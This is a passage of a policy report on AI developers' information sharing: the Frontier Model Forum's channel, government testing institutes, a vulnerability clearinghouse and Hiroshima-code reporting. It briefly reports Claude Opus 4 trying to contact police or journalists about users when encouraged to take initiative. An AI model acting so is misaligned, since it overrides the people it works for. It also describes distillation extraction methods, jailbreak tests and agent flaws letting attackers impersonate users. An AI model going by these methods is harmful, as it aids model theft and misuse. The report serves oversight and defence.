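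The members have very likely shared something of value. The Forum made its statements on behalf of six large companies, any of which could have objected, and its director cited the channel before Congress. How much the members have shared, and how quickly, is unknown.

Some outside evidence on the results comes from FAR.AI, which tested in July 2026 how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that other developers already used.

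Google had belonged to the sharing agreement for 16 months by then. It may never have learned how its competitors' defences worked, or it may have known and chosen not to adopt them, perhaps because strict filters also block legitimate users. The agreement's public terms allow members to use what they learn but do not require them to.

In February the Forum also planned to pilot sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement, and in testimony in June Meserole mentioned only the six members as parties. The Forum appears not to have announced any outside participant since.

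### Adversarial distillation

More is public about the channel's use against adversarial distillation than about any other use, and it concerns the members' business as well as safety. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone distills a rival's model in violation of its terms of service, usually through accounts that conceal who is behind them.

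The most valuable outputs are the steps a model writes out as it reasons toward an answer. Companies usually hide the full reasoning from users, so a distiller has to draw it out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes several ways to do this. A distiller can ask the model to solve a hard scientific problem and explain each step, correct a flawed line of reasoning, or grade another model's answers and justify the marks. The replies become training data. In a more elaborate method, the distiller trains an additional model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, then rewards the student when that model can't tell the difference.

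Each of these requests can be innocent. A schoolteacher who asks Claude to mark an essay and explain the mark sends much the same prompt as someone trying to distill the model. The scale of the requests and the pattern across accounts are more revealing. Competitors can help one another spot these signs, because a campaign that spreads its requests over three companies may look unremarkable to each of them.

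The companies went public about distillation in February 2026. On February 12, Google's threat researchers published a report on it, and OpenAI sent a letter to the House committee on competition with China accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the three companies. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach. The Forum published its brief on distillation on February 23 as well.

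On 6 April, Bloomberg reported, relying on people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts. Bloomberg Law carried the report as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the companies had "announced plans" to share information. Bloomberg's version is more likely, because the Forum's own news list contains no such announcement. In June, Meserole told Congress that distillation made other AI threats worse, but he did not say what information members had shared about it.

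Distillation fits the agreement's category of threats fairly well, since the category covers unauthorised access to a model. Useful indicators might include the internet addresses behind a group of accounts or prompts that recur across them. The Forum has not published what kinds of data the three companies exchanged or how many accounts they closed as a result.

The US government took up the issue within weeks. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of these campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, signed a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The administration promised to give companies more information about the attempts and to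 help them "better coordinate against such attacks" (Defense One, 2026).

#### Safety or commercial protection?

The safety argument is that a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the student's developer then releases it openly, anyone can use those abilities and no company can cut them off. Meserole made this case to Congress and added that hostile states could use distilled models to attack the United States. His example was DeepSeek. American companies accuse it of distillation, and attackers have used its models, but this does not show that the models' dangerous abilities came from distillation. He also went too far in saying that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" without a parallel effort against distillation. A hospital that patches its software is safer whatever model an attacker uses.

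The commercial interest is equally clear. A company that spends heavily on a model loses money if a competitor can copy much of it cheaply. FDD presents the matter largely as industrial espionage and calls the companies' cooperation a strong first step. Distilling only a model's ability to write marketing copy would break the terms of service just as distilling its hacking skills would, but it would endanger almost nobody.

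The sharing probably serves both safety and the companies' commercial interests, and the balance depends on which capabilities the distiller copies. The Forum's safety argument is strong for advanced coding and for science relevant to weapons. It is weaker for "general reasoning", another target the Forum lists, because that category is broad enough to cover most of what customers pay for. The agreement lets recipients use information only for safety and security, but a company that blocks a distiller for safety reasons also protects its revenue, and no outsider could tell the two motives apart.

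For this reason, the distillation case is poor evidence of how members would treat other information. A company that reports a suspicious network of accounts is complaining about somebody else, while one that reports a jailbreak of its own model is admitting a failure to its competitors. Three rivals cooperated against a common opponent, but we cannot infer from this how often they make such admissions.

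Pooling suspicions also puts ordinary users at risk, because a researcher wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to several leading models at once. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that finding distillers among legitimate customers would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", though Chan thought sharing among the companies could help. According to Newsday's version of the same report, American companies build on Chinese work too. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had based its latest product on an openly released Moonshot model. Using a model released for others to build on is different from running thousands of fraudulent accounts, but it does show that Chinese companies are not the only ones benefiting from the other country's work.

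### Companies outside the Forum

Twenty-three companies were original signatories of the White House or Seoul commitments or, like Apple, joined the White House list later. Only six of them belong to the Forum.

| Pledge | Members of the Forum | Outside the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
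| Seoul commitments, first 16 companies | The same six | Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Nvidia, xAI |

The count overstates the gap, because several of these companies mainly build products on other developers' models, and a warning to the original developer may protect them too. But others train their own large models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies for advanced models, and those outside the Forum include Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

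xAI is probably the most important developer outside the Forum. Its Grok 4.5 was one of the two models that broke easily in FAR.AI's test, and it competes directly with the members' products. If Anthropic found a jailbreak that also worked on Grok, it could send the details to five competitors under agreed legal protections, but it would have to make a separate arrangement to warn xAI, or publish the details. An attacker needs only one capable model that will help, so warning only the members may do no more than let them know which of their competitors' models an attacker will try next.

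Chinese developers are even further from joining. Zhipu made the Seoul commitments, but the Forum's members are using it to defend themselves against other Chinese companies and seem unlikely to admit a Chinese developer soon. Zhipu would still need to know about some threats unrelated to that dispute, such as a jailbreak that works on many models.

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments require companies to join the Forum, so those outside it are not necessarily breaking their pledges. The planned pilot would have been the simplest way to include them, because it would have let them share information without becoming members.

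### Reasons for confidentiality, and doubts about it

The Forum has a good reason to keep the channel's contents secret. A collection of working jailbreaks is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and the Forum describes some of the material members develop together as "too sensitive to release publicly". It also argues that companies will stop sharing if they expect a regulator to penalise them, a competitor to profit or someone to sue. Its narrow categories are meant to keep the exchange useful by bringing together teams that work on the same technical problems. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on when information that a company volunteers to an agency could become public.

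The people who vouch for the Forum's information-sharing channel all depend on its member companies. The Forum took in $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025 to fund all its work. The board named in its latest annual report has six people, one employed by each member company, and most work in policy or public affairs. It has no independent member who could review the information shared and tell the public whether it is substantial. The Forum is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations, though it has a policy against lobbying.

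There is also no public evidence that a company must act on the information it receives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, in FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to outside researchers who report jailbreaks but dispute how serious the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and make no guarantees. A report from a fellow member may get more attention because it comes from a company with similar systems, and the recipient may want to return the favour. But any response would be voluntary unless the unpublished agreement requires one.

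Wider doubts about self-regulation grew in September 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, half of the Forum's members, were planning a separate standards body without government oversight. Bill Gates had said the week before that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The companies had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new body would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things, but that its enforcement powers were still undecided. The three companies evidently thought that setting such standards needed a different institution from the Forum.

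Meserole told Congress that the hacking skills of the models released in 2026 followed a trend visible for nearly two years, but that policymakers' awareness of it had been "relatively low". He concluded that Congress should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. The low awareness is a reason to doubt that those channels were working well. The Forum's mandate had included sharing information with governments since July 2023, yet in May 2026 it was still exploring how to do so. The Forum was not solely to blame, since its public briefs did discuss AI and hacking, and its members could brief officials directly.

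None of the reasons for secrecy clearly applies to the agreement itself, which presumably contains no jailbreaks. They also do not rule out publishing combined figures for all six companies. Separate figures for each company might discourage sharing, because a member that reported many flaws in its own models could look careless, but combined figures would avoid this. The Forum could publish the number of items shared in a year, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and the proportion that led at least one recipient to change something.

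In November 2026 the Forum released a system for scoring jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which lets it distinguish trivial tricks from dangerous exploits, as a simple count would not. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the system to the standard severity scores for software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists, under slightly different names, the same four considerations as the draft that Anthropic began after the dispute over Fable 5.

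Anthropic's draft, for example, adds up points for the four considerations and places a jailbreak on one of five levels, from informational to critical, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. The level depends on what attackers can already do. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have scored well above zero in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A technique also gets no points for ease of discovery if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. Sharing a jailbreak privately can therefore leave it with a lower score than publishing it would.

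A common scale would let the Forum report how many serious jailbreaks its members had shared without describing any of them, but the Forum has not said that it will. It is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

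## What have developers told governments?

In 2023 and 2024, developers pledged to share information with governments as well as with one another. Each company has mostly dealt with governments on its own, through testing institutes and, since July 2026, a US clearinghouse for software flaws.

Much of the public record of these dealings concerns access to models rather than the sharing of information. A developer can lend an institute its new model for two weeks, and let the staff find things out for themselves, without telling them about a jailbreak its own team found last month or a test result that worried its engineers.

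| Channel | Who sends what to whom | Status | Publicly known contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with CAISI, the US testing centre | Developers provide models; CAISI reports flaws back | Voluntary | Two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent; weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak defences |
| Arrangements with the UK AI Security Institute | The same, with the UK institute | Voluntary | More than a dozen reports to OpenAI; weaknesses in Anthropic's jailbreak defences |
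| Direct briefings | A company tells officials what it has found in its own or a rival's model | Voluntary | Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| AI-ISAC | AI companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would exchange news of threats and model flaws | Proposed in July 2025 | None; no launch on record |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Companies and researchers send in software flaws found with AI; the clearinghouse sends out warnings and fixes | Voluntary | Intake has begun; no figures |

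### The testing institutes

The UK announced its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. At the summit, governments and leading developers backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release, but nobody signed a contract. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute early access to their latest models, and that only Google DeepMind had given it anything close to early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to going through separate procedures in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

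Clegg had a point, because two institutes that test the same model separately will duplicate much of the work. But sending the UK institute a company's own test results would have taken far less work than arranging access. Anthropic did give the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, and the institute shared its results with its US counterpart, which avoided some of the duplication.

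In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary memorandums that let the American institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That September, both companies published accounts of their work with CAISI and the UK institute.

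OpenAI has described the clearest public case of a warning that led to a fix. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates software on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

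Anthropic described a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and said it had restructured its safeguards in response instead of just patching that one exploit. According to Egan and colleagues, Anthropic also credited the two institutes with strengthening its wider security, risk monitoring and response plans. The companies chose what to put in these accounts, but OpenAI's includes a success rate and a repair time that CAISI could have contradicted.

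In all these cases the government gave the useful finding to the company, whereas the pledges were mainly about companies informing governments. The companies supplied the models, but there is little public evidence that either told an institute about a flaw it had found itself or an attack it had suffered. Such reports may well exist, since a company working closely with testers has good reason to mention known problems. The best-known warning from a developer to US officials, Amazon's in June 2026, was about a competitor's model.

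Other developers were less open about their dealings with the institutes. Egan and colleagues noted that Google's and xAI's published descriptions of Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 did not mention sharing information with the government. xAI had signed a memorandum under President Biden, and Google's AI principles refer to working with governments, but it was unclear what either company had shared.

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with the Commerce Department on reviewing new models before release. These agreements filled the most obvious gaps in coverage. A month later Meserole told Congress that many leading developers had voluntary channels to the government, including CAISI's. The three companies do not appear to have published anything like the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2025, so it is unknown whether the reviews have led to any fixes.

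Officials also need to be able to judge the warnings they receive. CAISI got between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year, while the UK institute was due to receive $88 million for 2026. The highest salary in the American budget for AI evaluation, a category that included CAISI's predecessor, was $164,000. OpenAI was offering up to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team. Egan and colleagues recommended raising CAISI's budget to $59.2 million a year.

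CAISI can draw on other agencies for expertise it lacks. It leads a taskforce on the national security risks of AI models, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, including specialists in defence, energy and health. A finding about biological weapons can therefore reach experts on the subject, though the company that supplied the model may not hear their conclusions.

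President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added another way for developers to share information with the government. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that agencies are to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

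The order rules out using this framework to require a licence or permit, so a developer can decline to take part. If a developer does take part, the order mostly concerns what officials may find in its model. The measurements are classified, so the public will probably hear little about the results.

### The AI-ISAC

The US government has tried to build separate channels for cyber threats. The first was the AI-ISAC, an information-sharing centre proposed in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director were to set it up under the plan. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than a sector such as banking or water.

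AI companies would probably use the centre to share information about threats with each other and with the government, which could then warn businesses about self-directed malware, for example, or a flaw in a widely used model. The proposal comes closer to the promises of 2023 than any other American proposal, because the centre would handle information about the models themselves. The CNAS report asked the government to ensure that the AI industry was represented in the centre.

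By February 2026 the plan for the AI-ISAC had got as far as a draft memo. Nextgov reported that Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, called it "pre-decisional" and said officials were weighing several options for how government and industry would share leadership. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to get the design right so that the industry would not later set up a parallel group. But the Forum's members had already been sharing information under their own agreement for almost a year. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched since.

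### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The clearinghouse moved much faster. Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with the Pentagon and CISA. Some early reports described a "coordination group" for AI developers and providers of essential services. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) traces that group to the same June order and names largely the same agencies, so it is almost certainly Gold Eagle.

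Its job is to handle the flood of software flaws that AI systems can now find. Imagine that a researcher uses Anthropic's Mythos to find a flaw in open-source software that runs in water plants. The report then goes through these steps:

1. It enters VINCE, an online platform run by the institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center.
2. Automated tools check whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it, then rank it against the others.
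3. Engineers from industry and government work on a fix for the most urgent flaws.
4. The clearinghouse sends the warning and the fix to the software's maintainers, federal agencies and the operators of the plants.

At the launch, the administrators were still building the last step, a way to distribute the flaws without leaking them, according to a senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

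Almost all of this information is about ordinary software. A developer could send Gold Eagle a thousand flaws that its model had found in other people's programs without mentioning how to jailbreak the model. Officials might still learn something about the model, since a sudden rise in serious flaws from one source suggests that the model has become much better at hacking. But a developer that used only this channel would tell the government very little about attempts to get around its safeguards, one of the subjects listed in the White House commitments.

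Gold Eagle is not for incidents either. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to keep reporting active security incidents through existing channels, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be reported there.

When the White House launched Gold Eagle in July, it said the programme had already begun to take in and rank flaws from several industries, but it gave no numbers and named no participating developer. Officials told reporters that the programme would use closed models such as Mythos and that open-source developers were taking part, but the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not say which ones. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the announcement left unanswered, including how long findings stay within the programme and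 whether a software company that learns of a flaw there may tell its own customers.

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collected security specialists' views. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor saw no need for the government to step in and wanted it instead to restaff CISA, the agency Congress had given this work. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on disclosing software flaws, was more hopeful. She thought a body that checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if well run.

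Moussouris doubted that it would be. The CERT Coordination Center doesn't have enough analysts for the expected volume, so reports could wait weeks or months. Attackers can now write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. A delay that long would defeat the purpose and leave a growing store of unrepaired flaws in one place for spies and criminals to steal. She also thought the Treasury lacked the relationships with researchers and software companies that this work depends on.

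Gold Eagle will receive only some reports of software flaws. Most people who find a flaw will still tell the software's maker first, and IBM, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have started their own coordination projects. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, expected researchers to use the clearinghouse for flaws that need a national response. Even this limited role would be useful, because the government knows more than any company about which systems foreign hackers want to attack and could tell operators which patches to install first.

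Companies also have to trust Gold Eagle enough to use it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, former federal security official Shane Barney said there was little detail on how the government would protect a company that reported a flaw, especially if the flaw had no fix yet. The main legal protection comes from a 2015 law. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the law's long-term renewal was still stalled in November.

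Moussouris proposed recording a baseline at the start. Without one, nobody could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. Combined figures would be enough, as with the Forum's channel.

### A task force without CISA

In October the White House added another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump said it would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA was not part of it then or a month later, when experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought CISA's absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

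The agency that knows the operators best thus helped run the clearinghouse but was not part of the body meant to coordinate everyone. An AI company with a warning for hospitals could reasonably take it to CAISI, Gold Eagle, CISA or the task force, and the public documents don't clearly give any of them priority.

On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relied on Reuters. Such reports from victims could show officials how attackers use AI models, including in cases the developer never noticed.

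### Will companies keep volunteering information?

In a CNAS report of November 2025, Egan and colleagues accepted that voluntary sharing had worked so far, but expected it to weaken because being open would put developers at a growing disadvantage to rivals who kept quiet.

Their main example is Claude Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that when testers encouraged the model to take initiative, it would often try to contact the police or journalists about serious wrongdoing by a user. The disclosure drew criticism. Other researchers then found that several leading models sometimes did the same, but Anthropic had already taken the blame for a problem its competitors shared. The next company to find something similar may therefore decide not to disclose it.

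Lawyers reportedly advised one leading AI developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation. The account does not name the company. If it is right, the advice discouraged cooperation on the dangers that governments most want to hear about.

The first example is about publishing. A confidential report to CAISI would not have caused the same embarrassment, so the argument applies less strongly to private channels. The legal example does concern private channels and is more worrying, although it rests on a single second-hand report.

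Events since then are mixed evidence for the prediction. More companies have signed agreements, contrary to a straightforward reading of it, but signing is easy, and the prediction was about how much companies would tell the government. Every developer also saw from the Fable 5 affair that a jailbreak reported to officials could take a product off the market for more than two weeks. Amazon lost nothing directly by reporting a competitor's weakness, but a company that finds a similar weakness in its own model now has a stronger reason to fix it quietly.

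Egan and colleagues wanted to keep information sharing voluntary for the time being. They asked Congress to protect employees who report dangers, and asked the White House to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case voluntary sharing failed. One possible basis for the plan was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Biden had used it in a 2023 order requiring reports from AI developers, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act had lapsed by the time Egan and colleagues published their report.

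The government would use this plan once it had evidence that companies were withholding information, but officials cannot easily see what nobody has told them. A year with few reports could mean that little had gone wrong or that companies had stopped reporting. Protecting whistleblowers would help, because an employee can reveal that a report was never sent. CAISI's own tests can also help. If its staff find a serious flaw in a week that the developer says it missed for months, they have reason to ask more questions.

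### A fusion centre, or better use of existing channels?

In July 2026 Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a new institution called an AI threat fusion centre (Hersman 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). It would combine information that different organisations hold separately. She described the government's handling of Mythos and Fable 5 as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along, without an agreed set of facts.

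Hersman worries more about biological attacks. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and agencies have warned each other about them for decades. Biological attacks are rare, and she writes that government and industry have no ready-made channel for sharing information about them. Models are also improving, and in 2025 a leading model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, though the test measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

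A developer may know that its model can help design a dangerous protein, and that a particular customer has been asking about it. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile group is looking for that kind of help. Neither can judge the danger properly alone, and the agency's information is highly classified. The CNAS report cites a similar failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when agencies held the relevant intelligence but did not combine it.

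In June, Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead, building on CAISI's agreements, the Forum's own channel and the ISACs. Meserole argued mainly that using relationships people already trusted would be faster than starting an institution from scratch. IT-ISAC had made much the same case against a separate AI-ISAC. Meserole also wanted channels to concentrate on a few useful warnings.

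Speed is a good argument, supported by the slow progress of the AI-ISAC and by Gold Eagle, which started within six weeks by building on an existing platform, VINCE. But CAISI, the Forum and the ISACs were all in place when the dispute over Fable 5 broke out, eight days after Meserole's testimony, and none of them gave the two sides a shared view of how serious the jailbreak was. It is uncertain whether a fusion centre would have done so, because the two sides' disagreement over what the evidence meant was as much of a problem as their lack of it.

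On biology, Hersman somewhat overstates the gap. The Forum's agreement covers AI help with biological weapons, and CAISI has a mandate to test for it. But the government has no regular way to tell developers which dangerous groups are trying to use their models, and for what. Existing bodies could take this on if enough company staff had security clearances, so a new centre may not be necessary. Someone would still have to be responsible for it, and no one is listed as responsible in the public descriptions of the current channels.

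The companies themselves asked for more of this in an open letter on 27 August 2026. More than 100 organisations signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*, adds Google. They warned that defenders had only months to prepare for attacks that used AI. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, sets out the requests:

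- Governments should strengthen the channels through which they share usable threat intelligence, coordinate defence locally, nationally and internationally, and pay for more of it.
- Security and technology companies should share threat intelligence with one another and build AI defences that infrastructure operators can use.
- Leading AI developers should give defenders their most capable models during major attacks, along with money, training and practical help.
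- Every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses and demand better security in what it buys and builds.

According to Sabin, the letter asks governments to share more information but does not ask AI developers to tell governments more about their own models. Developers would provide access and assistance, which could greatly help a hospital under attack. The signatories set no deadlines and made no commitments.

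## What did reporting under the Hiroshima code reveal about incidents?

Developers' dealings with governments are mostly private, but under the Hiroshima code an organisation can fill in a questionnaire about how it follows the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. In their 2025 reports, four leading developers described how they handle incidents, some in detail and some hardly at all. They mentioned very few actual incidents, and nearly all of those were already public.

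### From the code to a questionnaire

The G7 published the code in October 2023 with no way to find out who followed it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to design one. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from businesses, academics and civil society groups, and tested it from 9 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists developers, start-ups, research institutions and AI auditing firms among the testers. After the pilot, the OECD planned to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for organisations that took part.

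The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* gives 15 April as the date by which the OECD expected the first reports, with updates every year after that. The form had seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and keeping information secure
3. publishing information about AI systems
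4. governance, incident management and transparency
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. safety research
7. benefits for society

The OECD estimated that answering its questions would take three to four hours and told organisations to leave out confidential data. To take part, an organisation has to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, which probably rules out Chinese developers such as Zhipu.

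### The questions on incidents

OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains the full 2025 questionnaire. In paraphrase, these are the questions that bear on incidents and sharing:

- Do you use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks? (yes or no)
- Can a wide range of people report vulnerabilities and incidents to you, and do you reward them for it?
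- How do you deal with vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, including after release?
- How do you share the results of risk evaluations with other organisations, governments, civil society and academia?
- Do you keep records of the steps you take after a reported incident?
- How do you share information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse with others?
- Do you share information about incidents with relevant stakeholders, "as appropriate", and do you report incidents publicly?

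The questions closely follow Actions 2 and 4 of the code, and all of them are about an organisation's usual practice. An organisation can answer them all without saying how many incidents it has had, describing any of them or naming anyone it told. Only the question about evaluation results mentions governments, so an organisation can answer the questions on incidents without mentioning any authority. The questionnaire does not define an incident, although the OECD had published its own definition in 2024.

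Nobody has the job of checking whether the answers are true. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may ask for supporting material in private, and may remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report. But since the staff do not assess the substance of the answers, somebody else would usually have to notice the problem first.

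### Who has filed

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Most of the 44 organisations that filed them do not build leading models. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has filed twice.

Among the large developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed reports in both years, and Google appears to have done so too. Cohere filed for the first time in 2026. Reporting is voluntary, and Meta and xAI have never filed, so the public has no comparable account from either company.

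Amazon filed a report in October 2025. In May 2026, Amazon and Mistral AI were among more than 50 organisations that pledged to complete a revised questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026). Neither had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. Amazon's only report was then 13 months old, and organisations can also be removed from the list for going more than a year without filing.

### What four developers wrote in 2025

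The first reports differed greatly in length. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) was 10 pages long, Fayston Preparatory School's report was 14, Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* was 28, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) was 30, and Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* was 60. These page counts come from *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026).

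The table groups the four companies' statements about incidents and sharing by whether they describe a policy, membership of a body or something that happened.

| Company | Policy | Membership | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refers readers to its website | Has signed the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | None |
| Google | Assesses products after launch; has procedures for incidents and crises | Has signed the Forum's agreement | None described; links to a blog post and to the status page of its cloud service |
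| Microsoft | Reviews every incident and tracks repairs; tells government agencies "when required" and other developers "when appropriate" | Has agreed to share through the Forum; also runs its own programme for sharing software flaws | General findings about its incidents in 2024; one criminal case; two jailbreak techniques |
| OpenAI | Logs significant incidents and looks for their causes; tells customers, regulators or the public, depending on the case | Takes part in "industry groups" and research forums, which it does not name here | Links to five of its reports on misuse |

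Microsoft's answers are the most useful because they describe a procedure another developer could copy. After each incident, its staff list the necessary repairs, sort them by severity and set a short, medium or long deadline for each. When Microsoft confirms a flaw in one AI service, it opens a case for every other service that uses a similar model.

Microsoft also reported that all of its "incident-level events" in 2024 involved people trying to get past security measures or misuse a product, and that none came from an AI malfunction or ordinary use. This is the closest thing in the four reports to a statistic on incidents, but it is hard to interpret because Microsoft gave neither the number of events nor its test for what counted as one. Microsoft presumably knows the number, since it keeps exact figures on other subjects. It reported that employees had referred 396 sensitive AI projects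 for internal review that year, and that 6,798 people had attended one series of training sessions.

The criminal case concerned a group that collected customers' login details from public websites and used them to get into accounts with AI services. The group altered what the services would do and sold access to others, with instructions for producing harmful content. Microsoft cut off the group's access, went to court, seized a website and, in February 2025, named four of the people who had developed the group's tools. Microsoft's report describes a real incident in enough detail for other companies to learn from, but the incident was already in public court documents when Microsoft filed the report in April 2025.

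The five reports OpenAI linked to had also already been published. They cover misuse by outsiders, such as the covert Iranian influence operation of 2024, not failures of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI came close to describing a private exchange when it wrote that it shares insights with other AI labs in response to real threats such as spear phishing (fraudulent messages aimed at particular people), but it named no lab and gave no date.

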